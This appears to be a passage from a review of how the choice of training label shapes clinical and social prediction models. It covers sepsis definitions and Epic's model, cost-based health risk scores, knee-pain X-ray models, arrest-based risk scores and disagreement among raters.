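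They estimated it from the stage at which doctors discovered the disease, assuming that early disease can go unnoticed but that advanced disease prompts a test in everyone at the same rate. If one group's cases tended to be discovered late, they inferred that doctors had missed early cases in that group and added the diagnoses that more frequent testing would have produced. In simulated patients, whose true disease status is known, the under-tested group had 1.34 actual cases for each one an ordinary model predicted. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02. In the real records, the ratio for people without diabetes fell from 1.55 to 1.01.

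The ordinary model therefore seems to have missed about a third of the kidney disease that closer testing would have found. The real-data figure is less certain than the simulated one because nobody can observe the extra diagnoses. Estimating their number requires assumptions, including that the tests are never wrong and that the disease never gets better. The figure also applies only to kidney disease under British testing habits.

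## Sepsis models scored against different definitions of sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. By one estimate, it killed 11 million people worldwide in 2017. Treatment works best when it starts early, so many hospitals run software that tries to predict which patients will develop sepsis. The most widely used may be a model from Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records. In the kidney disease study, researchers had to estimate how many cases doctors had missed. With sepsis, they also have to decide what counts as a case and what hour it began, and both decisions affect how accurate a model appears.

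### How a hospital record becomes a case of sepsis

*Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) explains that no single test can confirm sepsis. A blood culture can show that microbes are growing in the blood, but such infections do not always lead to sepsis, and some patients with sepsis have negative cultures. Doctors diagnose sepsis from a combination of symptoms, measurements and test results. They cannot feasibly do that for 200,000 past hospital visits, so developers write rules that a computer can apply to the records.

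Sepsis-2, an older definition from 2001, requires an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, known as the SIRS criteria. *Machine-Learning-Based Laboratory Developed Test for the Diagnosis of Sepsis in High-Risk Patients* gives the usual thresholds: a heart rate above 90, a temperature below 36 °C or above 38 °C, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an abnormal white cell count. Someone with a fever and a fast pulse meets two of these criteria. Sepsis with organ failure counts as "severe sepsis".

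Sepsis-3 replaced this scheme in 2016. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly a patient's organs are working. Hospital records have no standard field for a doctor's suspicion, so researchers infer it from orders for a culture and antibiotics placed at around the same time.

The agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, judges hospitals by the SEP-1 measure, which keeps the Sepsis-2 definition and affects what hospitals are paid. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts cases using the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which requires a blood culture, four days of antibiotics and evidence of organ failure, such as ventilator use.

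Billing codes are another common source of labels. Coders assign them after the patient leaves, based on what the doctors wrote, and may miss a case if a doctor wrote "SIRS" instead of "sepsis". Al-Sultani and colleagues report that patients with a sepsis code usually did have sepsis, but that many patients with sepsis have no sepsis code. Codes also don't show the hour sepsis began, so *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction* used them only to identify who had sepsis, and set the onset at the first hour with two SIRS criteria and a failing organ.

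Review by physicians is slower, but they can consider everything in the record. In one project that Al-Sultani and colleagues describe, a committee of 18 doctors labelled 375 emergency visits. Two experts assessed each case, and a third joined if they disagreed.

How much these methods overlap depends on the patients. *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* compared Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3 in 618 intensive care patients with suspected infection. It found that 501 met both definitions, 29 met only Sepsis-2, 68 met only Sepsis-3 and 20 met neither. Most patients in intensive care are probably ill enough to meet almost any definition. By contrast, *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* found minimal overlap between patients with a sepsis code, patients who met criteria for severe sepsis and patients with a high score on a short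 version of SOFA.

### One model, three definitions

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of how the definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance. The researchers trained version 2 of Epic's model on about 250,000 past visits to Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston, using Sepsis-3 as the label. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not influence their decisions.

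The researchers then compared the same scores with three sets of labels for the same 198,494 visits. In the table, lead time is the time from when a patient's score first reaches the cut-off to when sepsis begins under the definition being used. Precision and lead time are for cut-offs that balance sensitivity against specificity.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that count as sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
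| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Precision | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model was trained to predict Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. One reason may be that 82% of the SEP-1 patients arrived through the emergency department, where the model worked best, compared with 64% of the Sepsis-3 patients. This can't fully explain the difference, because the AUROC was also highest for SEP-1 among patients admitted from the emergency department. SEP-1 cases may also have been easier to identify because the definition relies on measurements the model takes as inputs, such as heart rate and temperature.

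The precision-recall figures put Sepsis-3 first instead. This metric averages precision over all cut-offs, from those that catch few cases to those that catch nearly all. It falls when cases are rare, because a model that scored patients at random would get a value equal to the share of patients with sepsis. The model's value is about 8 times that share for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. Most of Sepsis-3's apparent advantage therefore comes from its larger number of cases. A nurse answering the alerts would still notice the difference, because more of them would be for patients who met the definition.

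Most alerts were false under every definition. At the Sepsis-3 cut-off, the model caught 82.4% of cases before onset but flagged 21.2% of all visits, so staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. Raising the cut-off improved precision, but never above 50%.

The choice of patients affected the AUROC as much as the definition did. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

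### Disagreements within Sepsis-3

Researchers who use Sepsis-3 can still produce different labels because it does not specify when sepsis begins. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods* (2024), Cohen, Foster and colleagues tested three readings that other researchers had used: sepsis begins when organ function worsens, when doctors first suspect an infection, or at whichever of these comes first. They used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to train three kinds of model on each reading to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

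| Onset of sepsis | Boosted decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ function worsens | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Doctors suspect infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever comes first | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

On each reading, the decision trees scored highest and the survival model lowest. But the survival model's 0.844 on the second reading is higher than the decision trees' 0.829 on the third. If two teams had each published one of these results, a reader could easily have concluded that the survival model was better.

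Much of the difference came from which patients remained in the data. The researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so readings that put onset earlier excluded more people. When they applied the strictest exclusions to the first two readings as well, the neural network's scores were all between 0.793 and 0.805. The decision trees still did best on the reading based on doctors' suspicion, at 0.851. Changing the window before and after the suspicion in which a rise in SOFA counted altered the number of patients considerably but hardly affected the scores.

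Three studies published in 2026 evaluate version 2 of Epic's model against a label called Sepsis-3, but they still define the label differently. Dutta and colleagues date Sepsis-3 from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, date it from when a patient first meets the criteria. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, replace the full SOFA score with the short version.

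Comparisons across the wider literature are harder to interpret. Zhang, Kirchler and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, pooled 98 models from 36 studies. They found an average AUROC of 0.87 overall and 0.93 for models whose labels came from diagnosis codes. They suggest that the codes correspond to later cases that clinicians have confirmed, whereas Sepsis-3 is closer to early physical changes and so harder to predict.

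Their regressions give that claim little support, though it is plausible. Sepsis-3 labels were associated with lower scores in an analysis that adjusted for other features of data collection (p = 0.031), but the association almost disappeared in the final model (p = 0.839). The studies also differed in their patients, their inputs and what they predicted (11 of the 36 concerned deaths from sepsis). Dutta and colleagues' comparison is much stronger evidence because it changed only the definition.

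A pooled average is also a poor guide to how well a model will perform in a particular hospital. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.913 across 34 studies, but a likely range of 0.660 to 0.983 for a similar model in a new setting.

A hospital can't use these scores to decide which definition to adopt, because a higher AUROC means only that the model could more easily separate the cases under that definition from the rest. A hospital that counted only patients in deep shock would probably get an excellent score, but its alerts would be useless. Cohen and colleagues' models did best when the onset of sepsis was defined by doctors' suspicion, but the researchers consider the worsening of organ function more clinically meaningful.

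The definitions also serve different purposes. Dutta and colleagues explain that the developers of Sepsis-3 wanted to identify which patients with suspected infection were likely to do badly, while the CDC wanted a count comparable between hospitals. Neither set out to define when a doctor would want a warning.

### A warning in time to act

A doctor has little use for an alert about a patient she is already treating for sepsis. She needs alerts about patients she does not yet suspect, early enough for treatment to make a difference. A metric therefore has to account for whether the doctor already suspects sepsis when the alert arrives, as well as how far the disease has progressed.

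*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians at three American medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). In these cases, a model that raised an alert exactly at the Sepsis-3 onset time would have done so about seven hours, on average, after clinicians would have started treatment.

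The median lead time in Dutta and colleagues' study was 3.4 hours. If the survey's figure also holds for those patients, the typical alert came later than clinicians reading the record would have wanted to start treatment. The comparison is rough because the patients differed and the two studies may have dated onset differently. All eight cases in the survey were sepsis, so the survey does not show how many patients without sepsis the clinicians would also have treated that early.

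Lead times are usually calculated only from the cases that the model caught, so a model that misses the difficult cases can still have a long median lead time. A lower cut-off gives earlier alerts but more false ones. An evaluator can also lengthen the lead time without changing any alerts, by choosing a definition of sepsis that puts the onset later.

A model's measured performance also depends on whether it is scored once per visit or hour by hour. Many studies measure whether a patient's score ever reached the cut-off before sepsis began, but a doctor who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospital visits, using Epic's model without local training. Scored once per visit, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they scored its predictions hour by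 hour, according to whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

The first approach favours the model because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so an alert two days earlier did not count as a mistake. For patients without sepsis, they took the highest score from the whole visit, but half of those visits lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

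### When the model learns from the doctors

Suppose a doctor examines a confused patient at 1:00 a.m., suspects sepsis and orders a blood test for lactate, which tends to rise when organs are short of oxygen. At 1:15 the model recalculates its score with the new order in the record, and the score crosses the cut-off. At 3:00 the doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and the patient's organ function has worsened enough to meet Sepsis-3. If the evaluator dates the onset from the 3:00 orders, the model gets credit for a correct warning one hour and 45 minutes in advance, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score crossed the cut-off.

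This differs from the familiar error of giving a model information from the future. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that the lactate order was in the record at 1:15, so a check for misplaced timestamps would find nothing wrong. But the order will be missing for a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. Such traces of clinical judgement can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and records of what staff did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, performed almost as well as published models that used full records.

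The first version of Epic's model was especially vulnerable to this problem. Its label came from billing codes and dated sepsis from when a physician intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan found 0.63.

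In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later tested whether the predictions of Epic's sepsis model depended on what doctors already suspected. Their data covered 77,000 adults hospitalized at the University of Michigan, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The model's AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. For predictions made before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, it was 0.47, no better than guessing. In a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, senior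 researcher Jenna Wiens said the team suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

The updated model does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adapted the model to its own patients. They first measured its performance up to the onset of Sepsis-3, then only up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came before onset. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 across the four systems to 0.80–0.90. In the cases the model caught, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first of these orders.

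In Oregon, the median lead time was 10.3 hours when measured to sepsis onset but only 3.4 hours when measured to the first sign of clinical suspicion. In at least a quarter of the cases the model caught, it had no lead over the clinicians. At Michigan, the median hardly changed, from 7.3 to 7.1 hours, but the study excluded 30% of septic patients there. They were excluded because they met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage.

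Dutta and colleagues also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act. For Sepsis-3, excluding those made after a doctor ordered a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. This is limited reassurance, because those same actions mark the onset of Sepsis-3 in their study, so septic patients had few later predictions to remove. Excluding predictions made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that drop may reflect a change in which patients were compared, since the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as it would if sepsis were more common among the remaining patients.

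An order is also a late sign of suspicion. A worried nurse may check a patient's pulse more often for an hour before anyone orders a test, and the record includes those extra measurements. Yang and colleagues suggest asking independent reviewers to read each record in stages, without seeing what happened next, and say when the patient's decline first became recognisable. An evaluator could then check whether the model's alert came after that point but before the clinicians acted. This would be slow and costly, and the reviewers would need to agree on what counts as recognisable.

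The label has a related problem that no choice of end point can fix. As Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if somebody eventually orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If everyone misses a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not septic, and the evaluation scores a correct alert from the model as a false alarm.

The opposite error is possible when clinicians see the alerts, as they did in Wong and colleagues' study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing because of some other illness. The patient then meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the model was introduced. An early alert could also lead to treatment that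 works before any organ fails. The patient then never meets the definition, and the alert counts as a false alarm.

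## Audits that score a model against a second outcome

The sepsis studies applied several definitions of one illness to the same hospital records. An evaluator can also compare a model's scores with a different kind of record, one closer to what its users want to know. This kind of audit starts with a model that does well on its own label. The evaluator collects a second outcome for the same people and checks whether people with equal scores have, on average, equal outcomes. If $R$ is the score and $H$ the second outcome, the check for two groups of people, A and B, is whether

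$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R = r, \text{A}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R = r, \text{B}]$$

at every score $r$. A model can pass this check when $H$ is its own label and fail it when $H$ is an outcome that matters more.

### Health costs and illness

Obermeyer and colleagues carried out the best-known audit of this kind, on the American care management algorithm that used total cost as its label. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted a patient's care costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the care programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

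The researchers had scores and later records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm treated the two groups alike when judged by its label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The second outcome was illness, which the researchers measured mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Tests also found that Black patients had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg), more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the difference in blood pressure alone implies a 7.6%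 difference in death rates, and that the difference in diabetes implies a 30% difference.

Both results can hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the gap probably has other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, discrimination, or distrust of doctors. If a health system spends 20% less per condition on one group, members of that group need 25% more conditions to reach the same cost, and so the same score. An accurate forecast of cost will therefore make them look healthier than they are.

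Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
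| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' predictive performance as notably similar, but the share of Black patients almost doubles from the top row to the bottom. "Similar" is a little generous, since the model trained on chronic conditions found about two-fifths more of them than the model trained on total costs. Still, a developer who compared only overall performance could easily have treated the choice of label as minor.

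The paper also gives a much larger figure, in which removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation made swaps only in that direction, and it used patients' actual conditions, which are not available to a model in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures how large the disparity was, and a developer should not expect to reach it by changing the label.

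Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

After the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the model's label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test counted health conditions. The result shows that the manufacturer could remove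 most of this disparity without a new statistical method, but not whether the newly selected patients gained more from the programme.

Changing the inputs can also help when the label has to stay the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained a cost model on a synthetic version of these records. When they left out past costs and demographic details, the model selected more Black patients at every programme size.

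Cost is one of several measures of how much care people use. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict use of care, which depends on illness but also on insurance, local hospitals and willingness to seek help. None of the validation studies they found compared the models' performance for Black and White patients. These gaps matter more to a hospital that wants to find the patients who need the most care than to one that only wants fewer readmissions.

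### Comparing labels before training a model

Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm already in use, whereas *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that developers can run earlier, on a small sample. The measure, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The more varied a group's records are, the more examples the network needs. AEquity estimates that number for each group and reports it on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means twice as many examples. If a label selects the same kind of patient in both groups, the two numbers should be close.

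Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to 1,024 patients, using the same three labels as Obermeyer and colleagues. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When they defined high risk by active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under every label, but least under chronic conditions.

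This supports the earlier conclusion about which label to prefer, but it probably isn't independent evidence, because Gulamali and colleagues used public data and the only public version of the hospital's records is the synthetic one.

AEquity also measures how similar two groups' records are, not how ill the patients are or how much help they need. When Gulamali and colleagues used it to choose a label for predicting deaths in a national health survey, the results favoured death within five years over death within one year, because the difference between Black and White participants was smaller (0.60 against 1.00). But a doctor who needs to know which patients may die this year can't switch to five-year mortality just because the groups look more alike on it.

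### Knee X-rays and pain

Researchers in the health-cost audit had to choose an outcome on the patients' behalf, whereas a study of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, used the patients' own reports of pain. Radiologists usually judge the disease's severity from an X-ray, using the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on White British populations. Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

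To help decide between these explanations, the researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray, how much pain the patient reported in each knee. A model trained to match the radiologists' grades could not have helped, because it would learn to miss whatever the radiologists miss. The researchers had data on 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested the network on 1,295 of them whose X-rays were not used in training.

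On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients', and the gaps by income and education were smaller. The researchers calculated how much of each gap disappeared when they compared people with equally severe disease, measuring severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by network |
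|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network's only input was the X-ray, so the additional 34 percentage points in the top row must correspond to something visible in it. The researchers found that the network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which would be hard to explain if it had only recognised patients' race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. Its predictions also helped to identify who would be in severe pain at later visits, even among people who started with the same pain.

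The diversity of the training data also mattered. Networks trained on diverse sets explained, on average, 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, while a network trained on an equally large set without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much.

These results concern differences between groups, and the network still predicted individual people's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using.

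The choice of measure could affect who has surgery. If doctors considered knee replacement for patients with both severe pain and severe disease, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the radiologists' grade and 22% under the network's measure. The researchers call this analysis speculative. They had no data on how surgeons decide, and nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

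### Arrests and crimes

The label for court risk scores such as COMPAS is usually a new arrest, which stands in for a new crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Its defenders replied that COMPAS scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, point out that much of the research that followed treated recorded outcomes such as re-arrest as the truth. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, likewise conclude that most tests for bias effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. A score that passes all such tests may therefore still be unfair as a prediction of crime.

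For some offences, researchers have measured behaviour without using police data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a study in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because the police had concentrated their resources in certain areas, Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than White people who did the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people were speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for the estimated amount of speeding.

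Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime more trustworthy because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with reports that police in 16 American states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept about 3.5 million incidents, mostly simple assaults, that had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. For each type of crime, they compared how often reports led to an arrest when the offender was Black and when the offender was White.

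| Offence | Comparison of arrest rates |
|---|---|
| Murder | Similar for Black and White offenders within a state |
| Forcible rape | Similar for Black and White offenders within a state |
| Robbery | Generally higher for White offenders |
| Assault | Generally higher for White offenders |
| Drug and traffic offences (from earlier research) | Higher risk of arrest for racial minorities |

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the crime. A label that counts drug arrests will tend to exaggerate Black people's offending compared with White people's, while one that counts assault arrests may understate it. A score for "any new arrest" combines these errors in proportions that depend on which crimes the local police choose to pursue.

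Most of the difference for robbery and assault was related to location. Arrest rates were lower in areas where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who have long been mistreated may be less willing to cooperate with the police. When they statistically adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the apparent effect of the offender's race changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. For this reason, they consider earlier studies that report a single "effect" of race unreliable.

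Race is one source of error, but arrest rates also varied greatly between places and types of crime, so scores based on arrests can badly underestimate the risk posed by people whose offences rarely lead to arrest. Fogliato and colleagues give sex offenders as an example.

### When the second outcome is also wrong

These second outcomes are also proxies. A chronic condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, people may describe similar pain differently, and police reports leave out unreported crimes. Someone who distrusts the label has reason to distrust these too, so an audit may seem merely to replace one questionable record with another.

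An imperfect measure can still be good evidence if the direction of its errors is known. Suppose doctors in the health-cost study had diagnosed 90% of White patients' chronic conditions but only 80% of Black patients'. The recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 conditions would then correspond to about 4.2 and 6.0 actual conditions, so the true gap would be larger than the one in the audit. The gap would disappear only if doctors had diagnosed Black patients' conditions about 26% more completely than White patients', which is hard to believe because Black patients saw fewer specialists.

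Agreement between measures also helps, provided that they don't share a weakness. A blood pressure reading depends on the patient visiting a clinic but not on a doctor's diagnosis, and it led to the same conclusion as the count of conditions. In the knee study, stress might well affect how people report pain, but it would have to leave a trace on an X-ray before the network could use it.

The arrest study is weaker because its errors could go either way. Fogliato and colleagues could compare arrests only with crimes that the police already knew about. If people who are less willing to cooperate with the police also report fewer crimes, the comparison misses more crimes in the places where arrests are already rare. They conclude that nobody can correct the bias using this dataset alone. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) later developed a method for estimating how much crime goes unobserved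 and how this affects risk scores. Such estimates suggest that among people with the same low risk score, Black people commit fewer crimes on average than White people. For high scores, the result depends on how closely arrests are assumed to track crime.

One alternative is to choose an outcome that is easier to record. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, rates studies that predict missed court dates or parole violations as more reliable, because these outcomes depend less on police resources. The label becomes more accurate, but it may measure something different. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that missed court dates, like re-arrests, may be a poor measure of criminal activity. A judge who is worried about violence learns little from an accurate forecast of missed hearings.

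Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that when a better outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, researchers could collect it for a small group. That data might not be enough to train a model, but it could show which inputs make the predictions better or worse.

An audit that compares groups will also pass a model whose label is equally wrong for Black and White patients, because their outcomes at each score will match. A count of chronic conditions could pass this way and still poorly predict who would benefit from a nurse's calls. No comparison between racial groups would have revealed that the German insurer's software was picking patients too ill to benefit.

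### Whether a better label is enough

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable, mainly by putting more work into choosing and producing labels. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in detail: tools for pre-trial risk, child maltreatment, hiring, school dropout, credit, suicide, medical risk and life insurance.

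They raise seven objections to such systems. One is *target-construct mismatch*, a gap between the label a model predicts, which they call the "target", and what its developer wants to know. They find at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. The evidence of mismatch is concrete for pre-trial risk, child maltreatment and medical risk, and partial or circumstantial for the other five.

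Hiring shows why they expect the problem to recur. An employer wants people who will do the job well, so a developer might build a hiring tool to predict a salesperson's sales, whether a flight attendant stays for a year, or a tutor's ratings from clients. Sales figures leave out whether someone helps colleagues, and students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased. A developer could add more measures, but employers may not know precisely what good performance is, or may value several things that no single number captures. An organisation's goal may also differ from the public's, as when police want to issue more speeding tickets and residents want safer roads.

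Wang and colleagues accept that social scientists have always used imperfect measures. But social scientists mostly use them to study groups, where some errors average out, while these systems make decisions about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

The eight cases support the claim that mismatch is widespread among prominent systems. They don't show how common it is in general, because Wang and colleagues chose systems with serious consequences and enough documentation to criticise. Finding a mismatch also doesn't show how large it is. Any measure of health will be imperfect, but a count of chronic conditions was a much closer measure of illness than cost was. People's judgement is also imperfect, and in the health-cost study the doctors' decisions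 reduced the disparity far less than a new label would have.

How much a developer can repair a system depends on whether a better record exists. The manufacturer of the cost algorithm already had diagnoses for millions of patients and could add them to the label. A developer of a court tool has no comparable record of undetected crimes, so Wang and colleagues' pessimism is better justified there. Their suggested alternatives include simple published criteria and, when places are scarce, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. These avoid predicting an individual's future, but someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how to measure them.

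Their proposal about the burden of proof is useful even where a better label exists. The manufacturer had the data to compare cost with illness, and it confirmed the disparity in its own records after outside researchers contacted it.

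## Labels that people disagree about

Arrests and chronic conditions leave records, but many other labels come only from people's judgements. No instrument can measure whether an online comment is toxic or a chatbot's answer is helpful, so developers ask several raters about each item and combine their answers into a single *gold label*, which they treat as correct. When raters disagree about an item, even a model that matches every gold label will give an answer that many of them reject.

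### From several answers to one label

Dataset builders usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, its gold label is "toxic", just as it would be if all five had. The label doesn't record how large the majority was or who disagreed.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a more elaborate method that estimates the labels and each rater's reliability together. It starts from a rough guess at the labels, works out how often each rater departs from them, recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats these steps until the results settle. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters, points out that such methods assume one true label per item and therefore attribute disagreement to unreliable raters. That assumption makes sense when a few careless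 people are labelling photographs of cats, but on a contested question it could reduce the weight given to someone who consistently holds a minority view.

Majority voting can hide a lot of disagreement. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the raters were unanimous about only 1.3%. At least one rater therefore disagreed about roughly three-quarters of the tweets that the majority called hate speech. The company that supplied the ratings still reported 92% agreement, probably because raters mostly agreed about the other tweets.

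Some developers remove disputed items from the test. This can raise a model's score, but Gordon and colleagues point out that such items will still come up when people use the model.

### Scoring a model against every rater

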